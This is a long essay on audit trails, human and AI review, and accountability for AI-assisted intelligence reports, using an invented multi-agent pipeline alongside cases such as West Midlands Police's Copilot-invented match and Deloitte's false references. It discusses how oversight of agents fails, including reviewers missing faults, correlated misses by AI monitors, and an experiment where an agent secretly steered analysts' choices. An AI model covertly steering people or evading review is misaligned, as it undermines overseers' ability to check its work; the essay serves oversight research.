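Intelligence agencies had a way to record reasoning long before they had AI agents. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, devised the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), in which an analyst lists hypotheses across the top of a matrix and evidence down the side. She marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis, and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* recommends the method for controversial issues, when analysts want to "leave an audit trail". An agent could fill in such a matrix in seconds, so it matters whether the matrix improves the judgment.

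Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, ran a randomised experiment with 50 trainee analysts at a UK intelligence organisation. Half first had a half-day of ACH training. All 50 then worked out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using each tribe's share of the population and 12 facts about him, such as the languages he spoke. The correct answer had a probability of 46 per cent.

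| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Considered how well each fact separated the tribes | 80% | 32% |
| Tested the conclusion against changed assumptions | 60% | 4% |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 64% | 100% |

ACH clearly changed how the analysts worked, in some ways for the better, but they chose the right tribe no more often. The last row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on an audit trail. Nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH filled in a matrix and then reached a conclusion that didn't match it. A reviewer who read one of those matrices would have been reading the case for a different answer. (The 100 per cent covers only the 16 untrained analysts whose working the researchers could compare with their conclusions.)

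Only five of these 25 analysts followed ACH's central rule of counting just the evidence against each hypothesis, so a defender of ACH could fairly argue that most of them didn't really use it. But agencies have to rely on the method as their staff apply it, and law students had the same trouble in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2020). With 25 people in each group, the experiment with analysts could also have missed a moderate gain in accuracy.

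Later experiments haven't found that gain. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases of graffiti by either a gang member or a street artist. The ACH group was no better at giving probabilities that added up, or at answering consistently when cases differed only on the surface. Karvetski and Mandel also describe an earlier experiment in which people using ACH tended to treat two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as independent, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap easier to see. A matrix for the port report that put documents 12, 27 and 41 in separate rows would make the same mistake more likely.

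The experiment closest to the hint in the tasking message used mock expert witnesses in Germany. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students who knew how to assess witnesses to review a case summary online, and told each of them which party had hired them. In their written reasons, those working for the defence emphasised evidence against the witness more than those working for the side supporting the accusation, but who had hired them did not affect their overall ratings of the witness. Using ACH made no significant difference to this difference in emphasis, though the experiment could reliably detect only medium or large effects.

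Otzipka and Volbert also list experiments in which ACH reduced bias among laypeople or helped people recognise which evidence mattered. The layout of the matrix may matter too. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) gave 161 university staff and students the same evidence in one of three layouts. Of the 55 who saw a completed ACH matrix, 62 per cent chose the answer expected from someone who looks only at supporting evidence, compared with 39 per cent of the 51 who saw the matrix with its rows and columns swapped. In a second study, 66 per cent of 62 Dutch military analysts and cadets already balanced the evidence for and against, so the bias that ACH is meant to cure may be less common among professionals than ACH's promoters assume.

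Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that agencies adopted their tradecraft on the authority of respected insiders without testing it, and that some of it may make analysis worse. The ACH results don't prove this broader claim, but they are a good reason not to give a report credit just for containing an ACH matrix. If a pipeline produces one, a program can at least check whether the conclusion follows from it.

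### Do reviewers catch more when they see the agent's work?

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each, using an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, employees of a large technology firm supervised the agent and could see its full list of actions. The final result was still wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart contained two.

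The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. People found the most errors with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and the fewest with a flowchart of the process. The researchers built the better ideas into a new display for the third study. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed "reasonable". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that listing and summarising an agent's steps creates an "illusion of accountability". Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy, but the rise in misplaced confidence should still be taken seriously.

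A better display helps people look up what an agent did. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about an agent's work, such as which files it had produced, and got 93 per cent right with a new display and 80 per cent with a standard one. Knowing whether the agent was right is harder. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent and felt confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure. They had run general checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. Confirming that every footnote in an intelligence report opens is a general check of this kind.

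Reviewers of forecasts also can't look up the right answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, simulated this by giving school leavers science and maths problems that were too hard for them. Each person saw eight answers from a language model, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each was correct. Each of the five groups of 25 saw something different alongside the answers. The rates below are calculated from the study's published scores.

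| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, seeing the reasoning raised people's acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by about 2. People who saw it judged as accurately overall as those who saw arguments on both sides. These results are more favourable to reasoning than the paper's conclusion that it persuades people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right from wrong. But the reasoning didn't help people reject wrong answers, which is a reviewer's main job. Arguments on both sides may have helped with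 that, but with about 100 judgments of wrong answers in each group, the fall in acceptance from 53 to 47 per cent could easily be chance.

Readers also seem to notice errors in a text more easily than omissions, such as an agent not mentioning the customer's hopes. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that when people read flawed chains of reasoning, their trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the answer, and omissions were the hardest flaws to detect.

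Palod and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which explanations made people rely more on answers, whether right or wrong, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. If that holds for intelligence reviewers, an agency should design the audit trail to show links from claims to evidence first, and the chain of thought only on request.

### Steps that look important and steps that are

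A reviewer who does read the reasoning will look for the steps where the agent made up its mind. *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, from September 2026, tested whether the text shows which steps those are. The researchers took written solutions to maths problems and had the model start again from each step, 50 times, to see how often it reached the same final answer. The importance of a step is the change it makes to that rate:

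$$A = P(\text{same answer after the step}) - P(\text{same answer before the step})$$

In one solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in setting up the problem, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of a point. The remarks read much alike, but the first had no effect, while the second raised the chance of the final answer from about 52 to 94 per cent.

In the main set of solutions, only about 2 per cent of steps changed the rate by more than 10 points. The researchers then asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text. The best model's score was a ninth of the highest the measurements allowed. Training a model for the task helped a good deal when the solution ended in a wrong answer, but not much when it ended in a right one.

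The researchers also gave a small model 100 moral dilemmas, with and without a cue suggesting the answer. The share of responses containing at least one step that mattered fell from 58 per cent without the cue to 15 per cent with it. The cue had mostly settled the answer before the reasoning began. If the hint in the tasking message had the same effect, the port pipeline's log could contain pages of reasoning with no turning point for a reviewer to find.

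The judges were models, so people might do better, and the solutions came from small models working mostly on maths. A step can also be logically necessary and still score zero, because the model would have reached the answer anyway. Even so, many of the sentences a reviewer highlights as decisive probably weren't.

### AI reviewers

A language model can read all 3,400 events without fatigue. It can also compare every statement in the report with every document, which would take a person 56 hours. This coverage is the best reason to use one, especially for narrow questions such as whether a passage supports a claim or whether a summary dropped a caveat.

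AI reviewers are much less reliable at finding where things went wrong, as the tests on failed runs showed. Of the 0.5 per cent of steps that the trained models in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* rated most important, 55 to 60 per cent were important when the answer was wrong, but only 8 to 16 per cent when it was right. In a log of 3,400 events, the top 0.5 per cent would be 17 events. At those rates, nine or ten of them would be worth a human reviewer's time if the answer was wrong, and one to three if it was right. When the answer is a forecast, she doesn't yet know whether it is right.

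An AI reviewer may also share the agents' blind spots. Suppose the pipeline's critic misses 30 per cent of faults and a separate AI reviewer also misses 30 per cent. If their misses are unrelated, 9 per cent of faults get past both. If they run on the same model and miss exactly the same faults, 30 per cent get past both and the second review adds nothing. Counting its approval as independent evidence would repeat the mistake with the three news articles. None of the experiments above measured where real systems fall between 9 and 30 per cent.

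Using a model from another developer should reduce the overlap, though both models may have learned from much the same text. An AI reviewer that reads the whole log also reads the tasking message, so the hint that may have swayed the analysts can sway the reviewer too. An agency could give one reviewer only the claims and documents, and ask another only whether the tasking message favours a particular answer.

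### Rituals and deterrence

*The Audit Society* (1997), by the British accounting scholar Michael Power, is the best-known account of how checking can become a formality. It describes how auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services. Auditors often lacked the time or expertise to judge the work itself, so they examined the organisation's systems for checking its own work. Organisations responded by producing documents for auditors to examine. These audits, which Power called "rituals of verification", reassured people whether or not the work was any good, and when something went wrong, the usual response was to demand more auditing.

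This could happen to the port report. The agency could show an inspector that the log has all 3,400 events, that the hash chain is intact and that a reviewer signed the form, even if the customer had counted one news report three times. The raters who had to reward headings, and the analysts whose matrices didn't match their conclusions, are small examples of what Power described.

The main reply is that a record can deter people even if nobody reads it. An official who knows that the agency keeps every tasking message may hesitate to name the answer she hopes for. Reviewers don't have to open many logs to have this effect. If they open 1 in 20 at random and an official writes 50 tasking messages a year, they have a 92 per cent chance of reading at least one of hers.

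This is a good argument about people, but it applies poorly to agents. A language model has no career to protect, so a log doesn't make it more careful. Deterrence works on people only if they know about the log and expect consequences, and it can also push them in unhelpful directions. The official might pass on her hopes by telephone to keep them out of the log. Marcoci and colleagues worry that grading against the standards could encourage analysts to play safe, when a useful assessment sometimes has to take a risk.

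### A test with planted faults

Power's argument and the reply to it both sound plausible, and an agency can't tell from the log which one fits its own reviews. It can find out by planting faults in draft reports and counting how many its reviewers catch with and without the audit trail. If the trail is a ritual, reviewers will catch about as many faults without it, though having it may make them more confident.

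Researchers already use planted errors to study how people rely on AI. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists several such experiments. In one, an AI-generated customer profile gave a made-up answer to a question it had no data on, and the researchers recorded whether users adopted that answer.

In a hypothetical version for the port pipeline's agency, the testers prepare 40 drafts with one fault in each. Ten reviewers read eight drafts each, four with the audit trail and four without, and have two hours per draft. Each draft goes to one reviewer with the trail and one without. The reviewers catch 24 of the 40 faults with the trail (60 per cent) and 14 without it (35 per cent). The difference is 25 percentage points, and the formula used for the reruns gives an approximate 95 per cent interval of 4 to 46 points. The trail probably helps, but the benefit could be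 anything from slight to very large. Narrowing the interval to 10 points either way would take about 180 reviews with the trail and 180 without. The 80 reviews here take 160 hours, less than it would take to read two logs from start to finish.

The choice of faults can decide the result, so the testers should break it down. Suppose the invented drafts contain eight faults of each of five kinds:

| Planted fault | Caught with the trail | Caught without it |
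|---|---|---|
| A claim that its source doesn't support | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Several documents with one origin | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| A caveat lost in a summary | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Contrary evidence left out | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| A tasking message that names the hoped-for answer | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

More than half of the trail's advantage comes from the last row, where reviewers without the trail could not have caught the problem because they never saw the tasking message. Without that row, reviewers with the trail scored 18 of 32 and those without it scored 14 of 32, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On these figures, the agency might get much of the benefit by attaching the tasking message to every draft, which would take almost no effort.

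Some of the drafts in a real test should have no planted fault, because a reviewer who objects to everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The testers should ask reviewers how confident they are, since Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a better display could raise confidence in wrong answers. Reviewers shouldn't know which kinds of fault to expect, or they will search for those and neglect the rest of the draft.

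This test can't measure deterrence, which happens before a draft exists. To measure that, the agency could tell a random half of its officials that reviewers will read a sample of their tasking messages, then compare how often officials in each half name the answer they want.

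## Who answers for the report

A reviewer who finds a fault in a draft can write it down, but she usually can't make anyone explain it. That requires a named person who has adopted the judgment, a body that can demand the record and question that person, and consequences for a bad answer. A log provides none of these three things, all of which are required by Bovens's definition of accountability.

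In the invented case, a forum would have too many people to question. An official wrote the tasking message, a technical team set up the six agents, a company supplied the model, and a manager sent the report to the customer. Each could truthfully say they didn't choose the words "very likely".

### A person who adopts the judgment

In Martin's description, decision-makers delegate analytic work to an intelligence service. A service that uses a pipeline passes that work on to software. The service can ask a human analyst to defend her reasoning a year later, and her career depends partly on her answer. It can't hold an agent accountable in this way, so a person has to adopt the judgment before the report goes out. That person should be prepared to defend the judgment as if she had written it, and she needs the power to change its stated likelihood or stop the report.

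Her signature wouldn't prove that she had formed a view of her own. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic asked 50 professional analysts to evaluate an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative with the help of an AI agent. The analysts made five choices, each between two reasonable options, such as measuring yield per hectare or per dollar spent. The experimenters had secretly given the agent a random preference for each choice, and the analysts followed it almost every time. About half of those who answered a later survey considered the final recommendation more their own than the AI's. The analysts did nothing wrong, since both options were reasonable, and they might have resisted a bad suggestion. But many of them would have signed in good faith a result that a random draw had shaped.

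An agency would learn more if the signatory wrote down her own estimate, based on the main sources, before opening the draft. If she writes 65 per cent and then signs "very likely", a forum can ask her what changed her mind.

Naming one person can also put the blame in the wrong place. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, the blame tends to fall on the nearest human, who may have had little control over it. She compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash, except that the person protects the system rather than the people inside. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised for, and much of the attention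 afterwards went to their mistakes.

An analyst who signs AI drafts can easily end up in this position. Suppose her manager expects six reports in an eight-hour day, which leaves 80 minutes for each. At six minutes a claim, she could check 13 of the 24 factual claims in a report like the one on the port, with almost no time left for the judgments. If the report turned out badly, the log would show her name and the time of her approval, possibly the only human action among 3,400 events, but not the manager's quota.

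Dropping the signature would be worse, because then nobody would answer for the judgment. The agency can instead record who made the other decisions, including who wrote the question, who approved the agents' instructions, and who decided how long a check should take. A forum could then ask the analyst about the judgment and her manager about the 80 minutes. It should also ask the analyst whether she has ever refused to sign a report and, if so, what happened.

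### Who can demand the record in the United States

Several US bodies could examine an AI-written assessment, with very different access and powers.

| Body | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Head of the agency | Anything the agency holds | Withdraw a report, discipline staff, change the process |
| ODNI's product evaluators | Finished reports on topics that ODNI picks each year | Report findings to Congress and the agencies |
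| ODNI's Analytic Ombuds | Analysts' complaints and the results of any inquiry | Advise, arbitrate and recommend |
| Inspector general | The agency's records, staff and contractors | Investigate, report and recommend |
| Congressional intelligence committees | Briefings, documents and testimony | Hold hearings, issue subpoenas, change laws and budgets |
| The agency's chief AI officer | Its AI systems and the results of their audits | Oversee the systems and respond to faulty output |

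ODNI's ICD 203 gives the main duty to agency heads. They must ensure that reports apply the standards. They must also run an internal evaluation programme, report on it every year, and name someone to deal with analysts' concerns. An agency head can obtain the whole log and impose any of the usual consequences. But a serious failure also reflects badly on the head, who so has a reason not to investigate thoroughly.

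ODNI's evaluators are more detached, but they grade finished reports and don't have to open the log.

The Analytic Ombuds is a senior official who handles complaints of bias or political pressure. The post is formally independent, though the ombuds reports to the same deputy director who runs the evaluations. Analysts outside ODNI must first use their own agency's procedures, unless they believe those won't keep the complaint confidential. The ombuds can open an inquiry and make recommendations, but ICD 203 gives the post no power to retract a report or punish anyone.

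This protection depends largely on analysts noticing pressure and objecting to it. In the invented pipeline, the customer's hoped-for answer went to software, which would not report the pressure. An agency could partly compensate by having a reviewer check tasking messages for stated preferences and send the worst ones to the ombuds.

An inspector general has the strongest right to the log. By law, the CIA's inspector general has direct access to the agency's records and can question its employees and contractors. The director can block an investigation to protect vital national security interests, but must explain the decision to the intelligence committees within seven days. Inspectors general can't discipline anyone, so their findings matter only if the director or Congress acts on them.

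The committees have the most power over the agency as a whole. The president must keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, and they can withhold money or change the law. But they oversee so much that they are unlikely to examine an individual report unless it has already caused a scandal.

### What ICD 505 adds

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (ICD 505) is the directive that deals most directly with AI. It creates a chief AI officer for the intelligence community and one in each agency. Each agency must periodically audit its AI for performance and compliance, and must have a process for working out who is accountable when AI produces something inaccurate. Agencies must also register their models, test for unexpected shifts in performance, and tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced what they are reading, unless security prevents it.

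The directive states that staff remain "responsible and accountable for the analysis, decisions, and outcomes" they derive from AI. This rules out blaming the software, but it doesn't specify which staff member answers for a given report. An agency that applies the directive without giving anyone the time or authority to check the AI's work could produce the misplaced blame that Elish describes.

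ICD 505 also doesn't list the events a log must record. It requires agencies to keep data traceable from the AI's inputs to its outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". Each agency does its own audits, and its personnel must be able to review and verify the results. The directive mostly exempts free public AI tools that an agency hasn't modified, so a question to a public chatbot may fall outside these rules.

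It is unclear how much of the directive still applies. It dates from the end of the Biden administration and relies partly on an executive order that President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. It also gives duties to a diversity officer, and on the same day Trump ordered agencies to close diversity offices. Neither step automatically cancels the directive, because its stated authority includes several statutes. But the House committee's bill to establish a chief AI officer for the intelligence community suggests that committee members don't consider a post created by directive secure enough. An agency or supplier should check the current text before relying on any of these duties.

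### A football match that never took place

Three recent cases show how outsiders obtained and used records of a disputed analysis. Neither West Midlands Police nor Deloitte is known to have used a multi-agent pipeline, and the CIA's retractions were not about AI.

On 16 October 2025, Birmingham City Council's safety advisory group decided that supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should get no tickets for a match at Aston Villa. West Midlands Police had recommended this, largely because of disorder around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam the year before. On 24 October, the police gave the group a written report on the risks. The report included a match between Maccabi and West Ham in November 2023 that never took place.

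For *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, the chief inspector of constabulary, Cooke (2026), gathered about 200 documents, interviewed 20 people and watched recordings of meetings. Cooke still couldn't establish what the Dutch police had said in a call with one officer. Nobody had recorded the call, accounts of it differed, and the officer had thrown away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email.

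The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told Cooke that the force hadn't used AI for the report. Cooke learned otherwise from another interviewee, who said that the match came from a Microsoft Copilot search.

Members of Parliament had even more trouble getting an answer. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) describes how Guildford first blamed "social media scraping" and denied that it was an AI search. Five weeks later, he told the committee that the force didn't use AI and that the match came from a Google search. He corrected this in a letter the following week. The committee accepted that he hadn't meant to mislead it, because his staff hadn't told him about their apparently unauthorised use of Copilot. But it criticised him for not finding out after MPs asked him directly.

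The invented match first appeared eight days after the group's original decision, which makes it harder to blame for the ban. However, the group treated its meeting on 24 October as a fresh consideration, and the police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), says the report for that meeting "underpinned" the ban. The committee also found that a police letter of 10 October, before the original decision, contained questionable claims that came partly from an AI search. Anyone trying to establish the AI's influence would therefore have to trace each claim separately.

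The AI was only part of the problem. The police report claimed that Maccabi supporters had thrown members of the public into a river, but the Dutch police told Cooke that one Maccabi supporter had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. Cooke listed eight inaccurate statements and concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force's assessment. Removing the invented match would have left that bias in place, just as correcting the sources in the port report would leave the answer the customer hoped for in the tasking message.

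People whose job was to question the police had some of the evidence and didn't use it well. According to the Home Affairs Committee, the safety group failed to challenge the police account, although the events in Amsterdam were on the public record. The elected police and crime commissioner, who is supposed to hold the chief constable to account, said he was satisfied with Guildford's confidence in the intelligence, yet in the same session he quoted at length from a Dutch report that contradicted it.

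Guildford retired in January 2026, and the IOPC (2026) said it would continue to look into his actions. By late August, its investigators had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence. The IOPC is investigating five people. Guildford, one senior officer and one staff member may have committed gross misconduct, and two other senior officers face a less serious allegation. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings.

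Contrary to what Elish's argument would suggest, most of the blame has so far not fallen on the staff member, because four of the five held senior posts and were responsible for checking or overseeing the work. This could change, as the IOPC hasn't yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

### Deloitte's false references

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte to review the system that enforces the obligations of people on welfare payments. The report came out in July 2025. According to Fortune (2025), it contained references to research papers that don't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, noticed the false references and alerted the media. Emails that DEWR published include a journalist's query about works the report attributed to legal scholar Lisa Burton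 Crawford.

Rudge could find the fault from the published footnotes, but explaining it required Deloitte's records. In a letter of 2 September to the Department of Finance, Deloitte (2025) wrote that its team had used AI just before publication to shorten a summary of the court case and to complete and format citations. DEWR had agreed to the use of an AI tool on its own cloud system to analyse computer code. The team used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house tool, for the citations, and Deloitte mentioned no such agreement for them in the letter.

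MyAssist keeps its prompts and responses confidential in Deloitte's private cloud, and the letter included none of them. The government got a description of what happened from the company that made the mistakes. The public can read that description only because the Department of Finance released it under freedom of information law.

Deloitte's accounts of its checking are also hard to reconcile. The September letter says that staff reviewed the AI's output and corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) accepted in an apology from its chief executive that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both could be true if the review was too superficial to count as appropriate. The prompts, the AI's responses and successive drafts might have shown what the reviewers changed.

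The revised report disclosed that Deloitte had used AI. But the disclosure, as quoted in Accounting Times, named the tool on the department's system, and the September letter connects that tool with analysing code. An auditor who relied on the disclosure might therefore have asked for the wrong tool's log.

Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of the A$440,000 contract, according to TechRadar's *Deloitte forced to refund Aussie government after admitting it used AI*. Deloitte took the blame as a company, and neither letter identifies the people who ran the prompts or checked the results. This avoids scapegoating a junior employee, but outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone with authority over the work had to answer for it.

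The department told Accounting Times that the recommendations hadn't changed. They may well be sound, but if Deloitte could remove more than a dozen references without changing a recommendation, the recommendations probably didn't rest on those references. A contract for AI-assisted analysis should give the customer a right to the prompts, outputs and drafts when a dispute arises, because it may be too late to negotiate that right afterwards.

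### The CIA's retracted reports

On 20 February 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 analytic products. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, whose members come from outside the intelligence agencies, had selected them after reviewing hundreds of reports from the previous decade. According to the CIA (2026), an internal review led by deputy director Michael Ellis agreed with the board. Hoodline's *D.C. Spy Shake-Up as CIA Yanks 17 Biased Reports After Probe* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that the board reviewed about 300 products and that the agency retracted 17 and revised two.

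The CIA said it retracted the products because they fell short of tradecraft standards and weren't independent of political considerations. It released three of them with redactions, on women in white extremist movements, LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and contraceptive shortages during the pandemic. Lyngaas (2026) points out in *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards* that the agency had issued them under three presidents, including Trump. This counts a little against the idea that the board was targeting Trump's opponents. But many of the products concerned diversity or related social issues, according to Hoodline.

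Critics objected to both the decision and the people who made it. Senator Mark Warner argued in his office's *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (2026) that intelligence professionals should make such judgments, and he described the board's members as political appointees. Lawfare's *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics* said the retracted analysis appeared sound and noted that the board included Devin Nunes, a former Republican congressman. According to The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, several former officials who read the released reports questioned the CIA's grounds for acting.

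This looks like accountability, because an outside body obtained and judged the reports and the agency's head imposed a consequence. But the public evidence doesn't show whether the judgments were right. The CIA's announcement describes the three released products as departing from "the President's expectations" of independence, but doesn't identify the standard each product failed or the sentences at fault. A general finding of bias is much harder to check than a specific error. If a board retracted the port report for counting one news story three times, any cleared reader could check the finding.

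Deleting the reports would make such a check even harder. According to New Kerala's *CIA Retracts 19 Intel Reports for Bias, Failing "Analytic Standards"*, which cites the Washington Post, the reports will disappear from CIA databases, and policymakers will lose access to them. The agency may keep archive copies, since federal law restricts the destruction of records. It would be better to leave a retracted report in the database with a notice explaining why it was retracted, as scientific journals usually do with papers.

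The people who impose consequences may also have a stake in what the report concludes. Another article on Lawfare reports that the Director of National Intelligence fired two senior analysts in May 2025 over an assessment of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. A complete audit trail would give a fair investigator better evidence, but it would let a hostile one search every draft and discarded hypothesis for something to punish.

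### Legal duties to keep logs

The European Union's AI Act has the most explicit logging rules. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide these systems and the organisations that use them to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 21 requires a provider to give a competent authority access to its logs on reasoned request.

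These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as some kinds of policing and border control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

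Even then, few pipelines like the invented one would have to comply. Article 2 excludes AI that an organisation, public or private, uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A ministry's use of the same system for ordinary policy work could fall under the Act, but general policy analysis isn't on the high-risk list, so the logging articles often wouldn't apply. Where they do apply, the six-month minimum for keeping logs is as awkward for a six-month forecast as ICD 206's retention rule.

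The US Federal Records Act defines a record as information in any form that an agency makes or receives in the course of public business and keeps, or ought to keep, as evidence of its decisions and activities. A prompt or an AI's answer can meet this definition. An agency may destroy a record only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved.

The rules are less clear on how long the agency must keep the agents' messages. A general schedule allows agencies to destroy "intermediary" records, which are steps towards a later record, once the later record exists and the earlier ones have no further business use, unless they are needed as evidence of decision-making. Messages between agents fit that description well, since each helps to produce the final report. But they may also be the only evidence of how the pipeline reached its judgment, in which case the agency shouldn't use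 this schedule to delete them.

The rule on drafts fits AI even less well. Under federal regulations, an agency must keep a working draft if its author circulated it to other employees for official purposes and it contains unique information that helps explain a decision. A draft that an analyst sends to a colleague can easily qualify. When one agent sends a draft to another, no employee receives it, so on a literal reading this rule wouldn't protect it. The general definition of a record might still cover it. An agency can remove the doubt by asking the National Archives to approve a schedule that specifically covers pipeline logs.

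The public can't always see the records that are kept. The Freedom of Information Act exempts properly classified information and many internal documents written before a decision, so for most intelligence reports, outsiders depend on inspectors general and Congress to review the record.

### Limits on access

Agencies have good reasons to restrict access to a log. Cooke found that the West Midlands police report of 24 October contained sensitive intelligence that the force should have redacted before giving the report to the safety group. Somebody then leaked the report to the media, and a leaked pipeline log could do far more damage.

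Secrecy can also weaken the analysis itself. The CIA's review of the 2016 assessment of Russian interference in the US election criticised "uneven access to compartmented information", material that only people on a particular list may see. Reviewers of a pipeline would have the same difficulty. A reviewer who could see only 57 of the 60 documents in the port case might be unable to tell that the other three all repeat a single report.

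At least one reviewer therefore needs access to everything, but others can work from a partial copy. A hash held outside the agency lets them confirm that nobody has altered the rest. The Home Affairs Committee published the evidence it could and drew on confidential material for its conclusions. Cooke quoted each inaccurate statement and set out what the evidence supported. An inspector general could give Congress a similar list for an intelligence report, with the sources disguised. The committees could then question the agency about specific sentences without reading the log.

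Privacy is a separate problem, because agents may look up many people who never appear in the report. ODNI's ICD 505 calls for additional guidance when AI analyses information about Americans. An agency can hide names from most reviewers, but it should give each person a unique code and use it throughout the log. If it deletes the names instead, a reviewer can't see that three articles quote the same official.

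The effect on analysts may be the hardest to manage. The Contrarian warns that analysts will learn from the CIA's retractions which conclusions are acceptable. If every note might reach a political board, analysts could stop writing down their doubts, or record only the alternatives that look safe. Edmondson's concern about platforms that reward legibility also applies, since a half-formed suspicion is hard to enter in a structured log and easy to criticise later.

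Agents don't need this protection, so an agency can log all their steps and still treat an analyst's private notes as confidential. It could follow the ombuds's rules, which protect what analysts report in confidence except in cases of serious misconduct or violations of law. Someone outside the analyst's chain of command, such as the inspector general, should decide when an exception applies. Tasking messages should stay open to reviewers, because an official who writes one is giving an instruction and should expect to answer for it.
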